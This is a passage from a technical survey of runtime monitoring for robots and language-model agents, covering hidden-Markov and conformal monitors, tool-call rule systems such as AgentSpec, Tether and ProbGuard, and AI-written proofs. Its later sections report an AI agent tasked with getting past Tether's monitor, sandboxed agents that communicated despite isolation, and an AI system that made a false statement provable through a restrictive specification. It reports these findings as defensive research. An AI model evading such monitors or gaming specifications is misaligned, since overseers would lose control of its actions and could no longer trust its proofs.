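Much of the robot's model stayed fixed. The robot learned the rates of cleaning, failure and damage, but the rates of inspecting a chain, travelling and preparing for another attempt did not change, nor did the probability that a chain was already clean. Zhao and colleagues also assumed that all six chains had the same failure rate, because they lie close together. Most importantly, the list of states and transitions was fixed, so the model had no state for an event such as a rope catching in the robot's propeller.

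All these methods update only the model's numbers, so if a state is missing, some numbers will be wrong and more data cannot correct them. Suppose half the rovers in a fleet have a bent wheel, which the recorded state leaves out. Those rovers get stuck on 4% of attempts, and the others never do. If both halves have made the same number of attempts, the program estimates the probability of getting stuck at 0.02, and a million more attempts would not change that. The model checker then calculates an 80% chance of completing ten legs. The true chance is 64% for a rover with a bent wheel and 100% for one without, so the result is wrong for every rover.

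A system that starts with several models and discards those that observations contradict has the same limitation, because it can't add a model that nobody wrote. A monitor may detect that a trace fits no behaviour of the model, but this does not identify the missing state or show which actions are safe in it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that building the model's structure takes expert knowledge of both the robot and its environment. In practice, people have to revise that structure, usually after the mission.

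### The world moves during the check

The robot had to check up to 64 plans before an attempt. Zhao and colleagues timed this over ten runs. The number of plans halved from each chain to the next, starting with 64 at the first and 32 at the second, and the time roughly halved too. Model checking took almost all of the time, and the two estimators took a negligible share.

They found these times reasonable for the mission, but each extra chain doubles the number of plans, so 20 chains would give more than a million. Learning more of the rates during the mission would also add to the work. Topcu and colleagues point out that a system in operation has limited computing power and electricity, and can overheat.

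While the check runs, the system needs something safe to do. An underwater robot can often hold its position beside a chain. A car on a freeway can't stop to wait for the result. At 30 m/s it travels 300 m during a ten-second check, so the result applies to the situation the car was in when the check began.

Engineers can do part of the work in advance by leaving the uncertain probabilities as symbols. If the rover advances with probability a and gets stuck with probability s on every leg, its chance of completing ten legs is (a/(a + s))¹⁰. A program can work out this formula before deployment and only insert new numbers during operation, which takes almost no time. The formulas can become very long for larger models, and the program has to work them out again if the list of transitions changes.

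*Reusable LLM-Based Plans* proposes checking the current plan first, which also saves time whenever that plan still passes. When conditions change sharply, the current plan fails and the program has to check the rest of its library and perhaps request a new plan, so the delay is longest when the system most needs an answer.

### Verifying the re-verifier

Leahy and colleagues would like an autonomous system to work out for itself how far a change has weakened its original verification, and to warn its users. It would have to store and reason about what its engineers proved and the assumptions they relied on. A more ambitious system would also repair the verification by running new simulations or tests. "Verifying the autonomous reverifier then becomes a challenge!", they add. Any program used to verify the reverifier would also need to be verified.

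The rover's model changes every day, but the program that updates and checks it can stay the same if that program does not itself learn. Engineers can then verify the program once, before deployment, instead of re-verifying it whenever the model changes. Zhao and colleagues also want the program to run independently of the robot's planning and control software, as a separate layer of defence.

The engineers' proof would have to cover the whole loop, because any step may contain an error. Hartmanns and colleagues found that model checkers have returned wrong probabilities. A programmer who copied the printed rule for linearly updating intervals could get ranges that narrow when they should widen. If the re-verifier also adjusts its own methods, such as by learning how quickly to forget old data, the regress starts again, because those adjustments need verifying too.

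Even a fully verified re-verifier relies on data it does not check. In the dust, it would correctly calculate from 11,000 accurate records that the rover had a 67% chance of arriving, but the actual chance would be 57%.

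## Monitors that predict violations from learned models or from data alone

A rover with a bent wheel may complete several more legs before it gets stuck. To warn its operators before that happens, a monitor has to estimate the risk of a violation in the near future. That risk depends on the wheel's condition, which the rover can't measure directly, so the monitor has to infer it from other readings, such as vibration.

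*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) describes the same problem for an aircraft that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The aircraft's perception system reports the vehicle's position but is sometimes wrong, especially from far away. A single report is weak evidence, so the monitor has to use the whole sequence of reports to decide whether landing is too risky.

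### Inferring a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose states the monitor can't see. It consists of a set of states S, a probability for each initial state, transition probabilities P(s, s′), a set of possible observations Z, and the probability O(s)(z) of observing z in state s.

Suppose that on each attempt, a sound wheel bends with probability 0.05, and a rover whose wheel is already bent gets stuck with probability 0.04. A vibration sensor reads either "rough" or "smooth". It reads "rough" with probability 0.1 if the wheel is sound and 0.6 if it is bent.

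Forward filtering keeps a probability b(s) for each hidden state and updates these probabilities after every observation z:

1. Move the probabilities one step through the model, which gives Σ b(s) · P(s, s′) for each state s′.
2. Multiply each result by O(s′)(z), the probability of the observation in that state.
3. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.

If the wheel has a 10% chance of being bent at the start, step 1 gives 0.855 for "sound", 0.141 for "bent" and 0.004 for "stuck". A rough reading then reduces these to 0.0855, 0.0846 and 0, so the wheel is now about equally likely to be sound or bent.

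The monitor also needs, for each state s, the probability r(s) of a violation within the next h steps, where h is called the horizon. A model checker can calculate these values in advance. For a horizon of ten attempts, the risk of getting stuck is 0.07 with a sound wheel and 0.34 with a bent one. The monitor estimates the risk as the average Σ b(s) · r(s).

| Readings so far | Probability of a bent wheel | Risk of getting stuck within ten attempts |
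|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rough | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Rough, smooth | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Rough, rough | 0.86 | 0.30 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.25, the monitor would warn the operators after two rough readings in a row.

Filtering becomes much harder if the model also contains choices without probabilities, such as what the driver of the maintenance vehicle does. The monitor then has to track a separate set of probabilities for each way the driver might have behaved, and the number of sets can grow exponentially. Junges and colleagues avoid this growth by unrolling the model over the length of the trace and using a model checker to find the highest risk consistent with the observations, which takes only polynomial time.

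### Learning the model with ranges

The monitor needs a hidden Markov model, whose probabilities are rarely known. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) learns the model from simulated runs, where the true states are available. It gives each transition probability as a range, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any model within those ranges allows.

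Suppose the engineers know only that a rover with a bent wheel gets stuck with probability 0.02 to 0.08 per attempt. After two rough readings, the risk could be anywhere from 0.16 to about 0.5, and the monitor reports the upper bound. If the alarm threshold is 0.35, this monitor raises an alarm, but one that used a single estimate of 0.04 per attempt would not.

Skurka and colleagues compare their monitors with an ideal monitor, which knows the true probabilities but sees only the observations. They call a monitor cautious if it never reports a lower risk than the ideal one. An interval monitor is cautious if its ranges contain the true probabilities. But the program learns the ranges with the linearly updating rule of Suilen and colleagues, which does not guarantee that the ranges contain the true probabilities at any given point during learning.

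The program learns in a loop:

1. Simulate some runs and update the ranges.
2. Take a sample of observation traces and calculate the lowest and highest risk for each.
3. Stop if the average gap between the two is below a chosen limit.
4. Otherwise, pick the traces with wide gaps, work out which hidden states the system was probably in, start new simulations from those states, and repeat.

Without step 4, most of the data would come from common situations the program already handles well. But the step requires a simulator, since nobody can put a real aircraft into a chosen dangerous state hundreds of times.

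As the number of samples grows without limit, the ranges converge on the true probabilities and the monitor approaches the ideal one. This guarantee requires the learned model to have the same states as the true system, so it does not hold if the engineers leave out a relevant variable, such as the condition of the wheel.

### How the learned monitors performed

Skurka and colleagues tested the method on a board game, on pairs of robots that had to avoid colliding, and on the landing aircraft. On a robot model with 1,001 states, a monitor with single-number probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half the traces, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it.

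Most of the underestimates were small. On this model, the single-number monitor performed almost the same as the ideal monitor when results were averaged over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1. Both missed 76.1% of violations, and the single-number monitor gave false alarms on 17.1% of safe traces, compared with 17.0% for the ideal monitor. The miss rates are high because the average includes thresholds that hardly any trace reaches. The interval monitor was more cautious, so it missed fewer violations (70.6%) but gave false alarms on more safe traces (21.4%).

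The case for ranges is stronger when dangerous situations are rare. The researchers built a model with regions that simulated runs seldom reach. The single-number monitor had little data there and sometimes reported low risk for a dangerous trace, while the interval monitor's ranges stayed wide and its estimates high.

They also tested what happens when the learner can't see some of the state variables. On the board game, the interval monitor then underestimated the risk for a significant number of traces, although fewer than the single-number monitor did. On a robot model with hidden variables, choosing where to simulate reduced the average distance to the ideal monitor's estimates from 0.075 to 0.047. On a landing model with 1,170 states and no hidden variables, it reduced the distance only from 0.014 to 0.012.

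The interval monitor was also slower, taking 20 milliseconds per verdict on a robot model with 2,161 states, compared with 1.8 for the single-number monitor. That is fast enough for many robots, but the method did not scale well to larger models. On a landing model with 10,760 states, every monitor's estimates were far from the ideal. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that violations were too rare in the data. A version of the landing model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours.

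Compiling the monitor into a small automaton in advance might reduce the computation needed during operation. Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, use automata learning to construct such monitors and verify them against the hidden Markov model. They leave very long traces to future work.

### Predicting from data alone

Conformal prediction needs no list of states or transition probabilities. It starts with any program that predicts how a journey will continue, often a neural network, and uses the program's past errors to decide how far to trust it. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, apply it to the margins of signal temporal logic, which are negative when a journey breaks the requirement:

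1. Train the predictor on some recorded journeys and hold back K others for calibration.
2. For each calibration journey, predict the rest from its beginning. The error is the predicted margin minus the true one, so a positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate δ and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The allowance C is the error at position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
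4. During operation, subtract C from each predicted margin and raise an alarm if the result is not positive.

The coverage guarantee is

P(true margin ≥ predicted margin − C) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose the rover must stay more than 2 m from an obstacle, and the engineers have 19 calibration journeys and choose δ = 0.1. They use the 18th smallest calibration error, because (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 18. If the three largest errors are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 m, the 18th smallest is 0.5 m. The monitor subtracts this error from the predicted margin, so a predicted margin of 0.6 m gives a lower bound of 0.1 m and no alarm, while one of 0.3 m gives −0.2 m and an alarm.

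If the new journey comes from the same source as the 19 others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18. This guarantee holds for any predictor, but a bad one has large errors, so it needs a large allowance and raises many alarms. A failure rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration journeys.

The 90% is an average over all journeys. If 5% of journeys cross gravel and the lower bound is wrong on all of them but right on 95% of the others, overall coverage is still just above 90%. In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) address this by calibrating separately for each kind of behaviour, such as turning left, turning right or driving straight on at a junction. This also produces narrower predictions, because a single range no longer has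 to cover both safe and unsafe manoeuvres.

The guarantee also does not mean that 90% of "safe" verdicts are right. It allows errors on 10% of all journeys, so if the monitor reports only 20% of journeys as safe, all the errors could fall among them and half of those verdicts could be wrong. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues treat a positive lower bound as showing that the requirement holds with probability at least 1 − δ, which is too strong for an individual verdict. The guarantee covers only one prediction per journey, so a monitor that makes a new prediction at every step has more chances to be wrong.

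### When operation differs from calibration

The ranking argument fails if new journeys differ systematically from the calibration journeys. On dusty ground, the rover might slide further than predicted on most journeys, so its errors would usually rank near the top.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal thresholds to detect failures of a two-armed robot. It warns that the guarantees do not strictly hold in deployment, because successive readings are correlated and because hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the operator's behaviour shift the data. The thresholds come only from normal runs, so even under ideal conditions the guarantees limit false alarms but not missed failures.

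The size of a distribution shift is a poor guide to how much coverage a conformal predictor will lose. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain classification tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. All eight underwent the same temporal shift, but the loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%. Measures of the shift correlated with that loss at no more than 0.19.

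A monitor can also cause a shift by intervening. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a negative lower bound triggers a safety override, which changes the system's behavior. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating the safety margins in a controller can change the distribution of future errors and invalidate the guarantee that produced the margins. Its method corrects for this change.

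Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues extend the guarantee to shifts of limited size. One measure they use is total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If this distance is at most ε, their formula reduces to taking the error at position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉. With ε = 0.05, the rover's engineers would have to use the 19th error, 0.9 m, instead of the 18th. The predicted margin of 0.6 m would then trigger an alarm.

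When ε reaches δ, no finite allowance is enough, because the shift could make the error arbitrarily large on a fraction δ of journeys. The dust described earlier lowers the rover's chance of arriving from 80% to 57%, so the distance between the two distributions of journeys is at least 0.23. No finite allowance would then be enough even for a monitor with a 20% failure rate, unless the engineers could show that the prediction errors had changed less than the journeys.

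The published tests use much gentler shifts. In one, a simulated robot arm moved a box whose starting position had shifted by one centimetre in each of two directions. The researchers left out attempts that failed to put the box near its target. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on simulated drone swarms whose reference speed fell from 6 to 5.9. The estimated ε for one drone's requirement was 0.172, which used up most of the allowed 20% failure rate. With 500 calibration flights, the robust method had to use the 487th smallest error instead of the 401st. It reached its target of 80% coverage, while the ordinary method fell short.

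In another test with a target of 70%, the robust method covered 78%, 69% and 87% of flights with three different predictors. Each figure comes from 100 flights, so 69% is consistent with the target. Versions that also show which part of the requirement is at risk covered 100% of flights, so they were far more cautious than necessary. One of them took 3.1 seconds per flight with five drones and 7.8 seconds with ten, excluding prediction time.

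The main difficulty is choosing ε. The researchers estimated it from several hundred flights under the new conditions, but they acknowledge that in practice it is often unknown and serves as a tuning parameter. Engineers who had that many flights could recalibrate on them instead. Cairoli and colleagues similarly update the calibration set with simulated behaviour when a new car or pedestrian appears, so their guarantee depends on how realistic the simulation is.

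### Comparing the two approaches

Skurka and colleagues compared their interval monitor with a conformal monitor and a simple regression that predicts the risk directly from the observations. The table gives the results for the 1,170-state landing model, again averaged over all alarm thresholds.

| Monitor | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 72.5% | 16.4% |
| Interval model | 71.3% | 17.4% |
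| Regression | 74.8% | 16.5% |
| Conformal | 38.3% | 50.3% |

The interval monitor came closest to the ideal monitor overall. The paper concludes that methods without a model "lack accuracy and compromise safety", but the conformal monitor's results here support only the claim about accuracy. It missed far fewer violations than the ideal monitor but gave three times as many false alarms. These averages imply that it reported a mean risk of 0.62 for traces that led to a violation and 0.50 for safe ones, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 for the ideal monitor. The difference between violating and safe traces was about 0.12 for both monitors, so a higher alarm threshold might remove many of the conformal monitor's false alarms.

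Skurka and colleagues attribute the conformal monitor's poor accuracy to its being designed for systems with deterministic dynamics. The test used a 2021 method rather than the later one by Cairoli and colleagues, which is designed for systems that behave randomly. The interval learner also started with a list of states and possible transitions and could choose where to simulate, while the other methods received all their data at once. The result is good evidence for using knowledge of a system's structure when engineers have it, but it doesn't show that learned models beat current conformal methods in general.

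Conformal coverage holds with as few as 19 recorded journeys and requires no knowledge of hidden states, so it suits a system that engineers can record but not model. The interval monitor's estimates are guaranteed to converge only as the amount of data grows without limit, but they depend on the particular sequence of observations, and engineers can see which hidden state is responsible for a high risk.

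Engineers can also test a learned model's predictions during operation. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes monitors that check whether observations still fit a model with uncertain probabilities. Their limit on false alarms holds however often they check, so engineers don't have to divide the allowed error rate among repeated checks. In the paper's experiments, these monitors detected mismatches substantially faster than two earlier kinds of monitor.

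## Agents built on language models

The methods that learn a monitor's model during simulation still start from a list of possible states. Nobody can write such a list for an agent built on a language model. Such an agent is a program that sends text to a language model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a command to run or a message to send, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model.

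A reply of 100 tokens (word fragments), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms, and some of them are programs that could do anything the computer permits. Verifying the language model itself isn't practical, since the transformers in the 2025 verification competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters and language models have billions. The agent's environment consists of other software and people, some of whom may want to mislead it. Developers keep replacing the language model with newer versions that behave differently, and each replacement is a distribution shift. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit on AI data infrastructure, notes that model checking gives strong guarantees for systems with explicit models, which these agents lack.

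Engineers can still model the boundary between the agent and everything else, because a tool call has a name and arguments, a file has permissions, and data moves between identifiable places. They can then assume that the agent may attempt anything, and verify the program that decides which attempts succeed. Runtime monitors for neural network controllers work the same way. AWS, which offers such a control layer to its cloud customers, points out that the approach scales only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

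### Rules on tool calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for rules that a program enforces while the agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, and if the recipient is not a family member, the program asks the user for confirmation. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or ask the language model to reconsider.

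The check, usually a short Python function, takes the proposed action and the run so far as input. Nobody proves anything about the agent or the rules. The benefit is that the response is predictable, since it follows whenever the function returns "true", regardless of why the language model proposed the action.

Wang and colleagues tested 25 hand-written rules on an agent given 750 risky programming instructions and report that the rules intercepted over 90% of the unsafe programs. In their detailed results, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% after excluding two categories in which the programs did not contain the fault that the instructions had asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

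In a household simulator, the agent without rules carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took less than three milliseconds on average, while a typical run of the programming agent took 25 seconds.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the household agent, 96% of the actions that these rules blocked were hazardous, but they blocked only 71% of all hazardous actions. A rule against dangerous pouring banned pouring altogether, so the agent could no longer water a plant. Another rule did not stop the agent from putting a kettle full of wine on a hot stove.

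An AgentSpec condition can refer to earlier steps, but somebody has to program this by hand. Dogwood, a policy language that AWS released in August 2026, has this feature built in. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Dogwood's rules can depend on what the agent has already done. For example, a company could forbid messages to outside addresses once the agent has opened the salary file. This is a safety property, and checking it before the tool call can prevent a violation as well as detect it.

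### Proofs about the policy

Once permissions are written in a formal language, a solver can examine them before any agent runs. NVIDIA's OpenShell is open-source software that runs agents in sandboxes, or closed-off environments. A policy file limits the agents' access to files, credentials and networks, and a supervisor outside the agent's part of the sandbox checks outgoing requests. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor can let an agent read through an interface while blocking writes through it. A separate component, the policy prover, verifies which permissions a policy grants.

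Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, report that OpenShell uses the solver Z3 to check policy containment, meaning whether one policy allows only what another also allows. For a new policy N and a limit L, the solver looks for a request r such that

N allows r, and L does not allow r.

If no such request exists, N stays within the limit. The formula is built from two policies and does not include the agent, so the result holds for any language model. But the proof covers only one request at a time. If N lets the agent read a customer list and also lets it send e-mail, the proof does not rule out the agent reading the list and then sending an e-mail.

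Tether, a research system from Google, covers sequences of actions by attaching a label to every file and network address. The confidentiality labels, from least to most restricted, are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. In the paper's running example, the agent may upload a status report to an outside website but not the company's inventory, which is Sensitive.

| Agent's command | Label of the report beforehand | Decision |
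|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow, and change the report's label to Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so no rule that depends only on the command itself could treat them differently. The agent also has a label. When it reads a file with a higher label, its own label rises to match, because the language model may use the file's contents in anything it writes afterward.

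Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of 24 rules and proved seven properties of it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One property is that an agent that starts without secret data never receives any. The proof uses an invariant, like the proofs about cars:

1. Suppose that the agent's label is at most Sensitive before some action.
2. Only two of Tether's eleven kinds of action can raise it, which are reading a resource and receiving data from the network.
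3. The policy forbids both if the resource is Secret.
4. The agent's label is therefore still at most Sensitive afterwards, and the same argument applies to the next action.

The seven properties hold from every starting state that meets their conditions and for sequences of any length. They concern the rules and how Tether updates its labels, so an agent could satisfy all seven while writing nonsense into every file it was allowed to edit.

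The researchers then replayed recorded runs of programming agents from two benchmarks, 344 with an attack and 1,590 without. They compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model judges the proposed commands.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy as written instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

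The 100% comes from a comparison that includes only runs in which Tether could trace every action and leaves out attacks that break no rule about permissions or data flow. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by evaluating it on benchmark runs, so the results may be worse on new tasks. Real attacks are probably rare, and if one run in 1,000 were an attack, about 98% of the runs that Tether interrupted would be harmless.

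The proofs also assume that the sandbox works and that the agent cannot get around the monitor. Such assumptions can be false. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

### A Markov chain learned from recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics to estimate where a run is heading. It takes a set of recorded runs and a list of yes/no facts as input. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the ten minutes are up. Each combination of answers is a state, and a program estimates the probability of moving from one state to another by counting transitions in the recorded runs.

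To avoid treating rare transitions as impossible, the program adds one to the count of every transition that the engineers consider possible. If the robot has left a state ten times and three transitions are possible, a transition that has never occurred gets a probability of 1/13, or 0.077. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one. If this probability is below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its text.

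Wang, Wei and colleagues estimate that the household agent needs 530 to 100,000 recorded runs for the calculated probability to be within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. A weaker guarantee for a driving system required 185 to 1,016 runs. They used 30 runs per task to test whether the monitor was useful with little data. By Hoeffding's inequality, 30 runs are enough to estimate a single probability only to within about 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 gap between the thresholds they compared.

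The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024.

| Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent if it is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the lowest threshold prevented 28% of the unsafe outcomes but also 18% of the completed tasks, which is not much better than stopping runs at random. Warnings were far more selective because the agent could change its plan and continue. They prevented 65% of the unsafe outcomes and 20% of the completed tasks. However, a warning changes the agent's behaviour, and the researchers had learned the chain from runs without warnings.

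The threshold also mattered in the driving tests, which used a conventional driving system instead of a language model. In seven scenarios, a threshold of 0.3 gave between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds' warning of a violation and raised no false alarms on a set of safe runs. A threshold of 0.7 gave the longest warning, 38.7 seconds, but also raised an alarm on every safe run. Each check took about 0.1 seconds for driving and less than 0.05 seconds for the household agent once the program had stored the probabilities.

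The chain describes the agent that produced the recordings, and the monitor does not update it during operation. Suppose the old version had a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state at each step, and the new version has a 10% chance. Over ten steps, the monitor would calculate a 60% chance of staying safe, but the true chance would be 35%. With a threshold of 50%, it would not intervene. The engineers would have to record new runs for every new version, whereas a proof about a policy would still apply to the new version.

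### From commands to symbols

Each of these approaches relies on a program that translates text, files and commands into the symbols that a rule mentions. In AgentSpec, a Python function must determine whether a command is "destructive" or an object "wettable". When o1 wrote rules to protect important configuration files, the rules sometimes covered only the files named in the examples. In ProbGuard, the engineers choose the yes/no facts. The three for the kitchen don't include whether there is a pan on the stove, which may affect the risk.

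Tether translates a command's behavior rather than its text. It runs the command on a temporary copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It then converts these records into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows all of them, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

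These records do not show how data moves inside a program, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data went from the first to the second. This assumption causes false alarms. For example, a text search across the whole computer opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read them. Such reads accounted for 17 of the 74 harmless runs it interrupted.

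A missed action is more serious, because the monitor would apply correct rules to an incomplete record and the proof would still be valid. Sistla and colleagues call the mapping from observed effects to abstract actions the "semantic contract", and their Lean proofs do not cover it. They tested it with randomly generated workflows with known correct translations, and with an AI agent they had instructed to get past the monitor. The tests exposed errors in the translation, and after two rounds of repairs the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero. This is good evidence that the repairs worked, but the agent test used only ten tasks.

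Some requirements cannot be expressed in the symbols available at this level. Tether can establish that an agent edited a file it was allowed to edit, but not whether the edit was good. By the researchers' count, 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other could be judged only by their content, which no formal monitor can do. They suggest adding a language model to classify such actions, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

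Another option is to restrict what the agent can write. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a scripting system whose language cannot access the computer directly. A script can act only through a fixed set of operations, and the system checks each one against a policy when the script calls it. The monitor receives the name of every operation without having to infer it. However, the agent can no longer run arbitrary programs, which is much of what makes programming agents useful.

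### What the agent knows

These monitors check what an agent does. Sifakis argues that this is enough for traditional systems but not for agents, whose trustworthiness also depends on how they use their knowledge to make decisions. Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, and the agent finds two contacts with that name. If it guesses correctly, the transfer breaks no rule, but the user has no reason to trust the agent with the next transfer.

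Engineers can check this kind of property in a belief-desire-intention agent because the program stores its beliefs explicitly, so a model checker can compare them with the agent's choices. An agent built on a language model has no explicit store of beliefs. Sifakis proposes an architecture in which perception, reasoning and decision-making all work from a long-term memory that contains the agent's changing knowledge. He also criticises current attempts to evaluate "responsible" or "aligned" AI for relying mainly on behaviour. In his view, an agent has to understand the norms that apply to it and take account of them.

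An explicit memory would give engineers something to inspect, but they would still have to show that the agent's decisions depended on it. Until they can, rules on tool calls at least limit the damage from a bad decision, whatever information the agent had.

### Proofs written by AI systems

Language models also greatly reduce the work of verification. Sistla and colleagues used one to help write both the policy and the Lean proofs. They did not need to trust its proofs, because Lean rejects invalid ones. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified programs that check the answers of logical solvers, and no human reviewed the code. One of these checkers is as fast as the fastest unverified program of its kind. The paper warns that AI agents can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software, and it concludes that people should now focus on the specifications.

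Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same argument for the formal verification company Runtime Verification. They describe how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had a language model translate a software library into formal models, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. But when the same system writes the model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the model or the specification, a valid proof may show little about the program.

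The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence comes from academic benchmarks. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the part of Etcd, a data store, that keeps its copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the model in the appendix of the paper that had introduced the method Etcd uses for this. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The leading language models in that benchmark wrote formal models that scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

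Specifications can also contain errors that are easy to miss. One task in another benchmark was to formalize a deliberately false statement, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). One AI system restricted x to the natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and the false statement becomes provable. Similarly, a proof that the rover never gets stuck would be worthless if its assumptions ruled out every possible journey.

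An unfaithful model does less harm when the aim is to find bugs, because developers can try a supposed bug on the real program, as in black-box checking. They can't check a proof that there are no bugs this way. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into models with a conventional program that follows a precise definition of the programming language, since engineers can verify that translator once and fix its errors permanently. Running the model and the original program on the same inputs and comparing the results takes less work, but it can only reveal differences, not rule them out.
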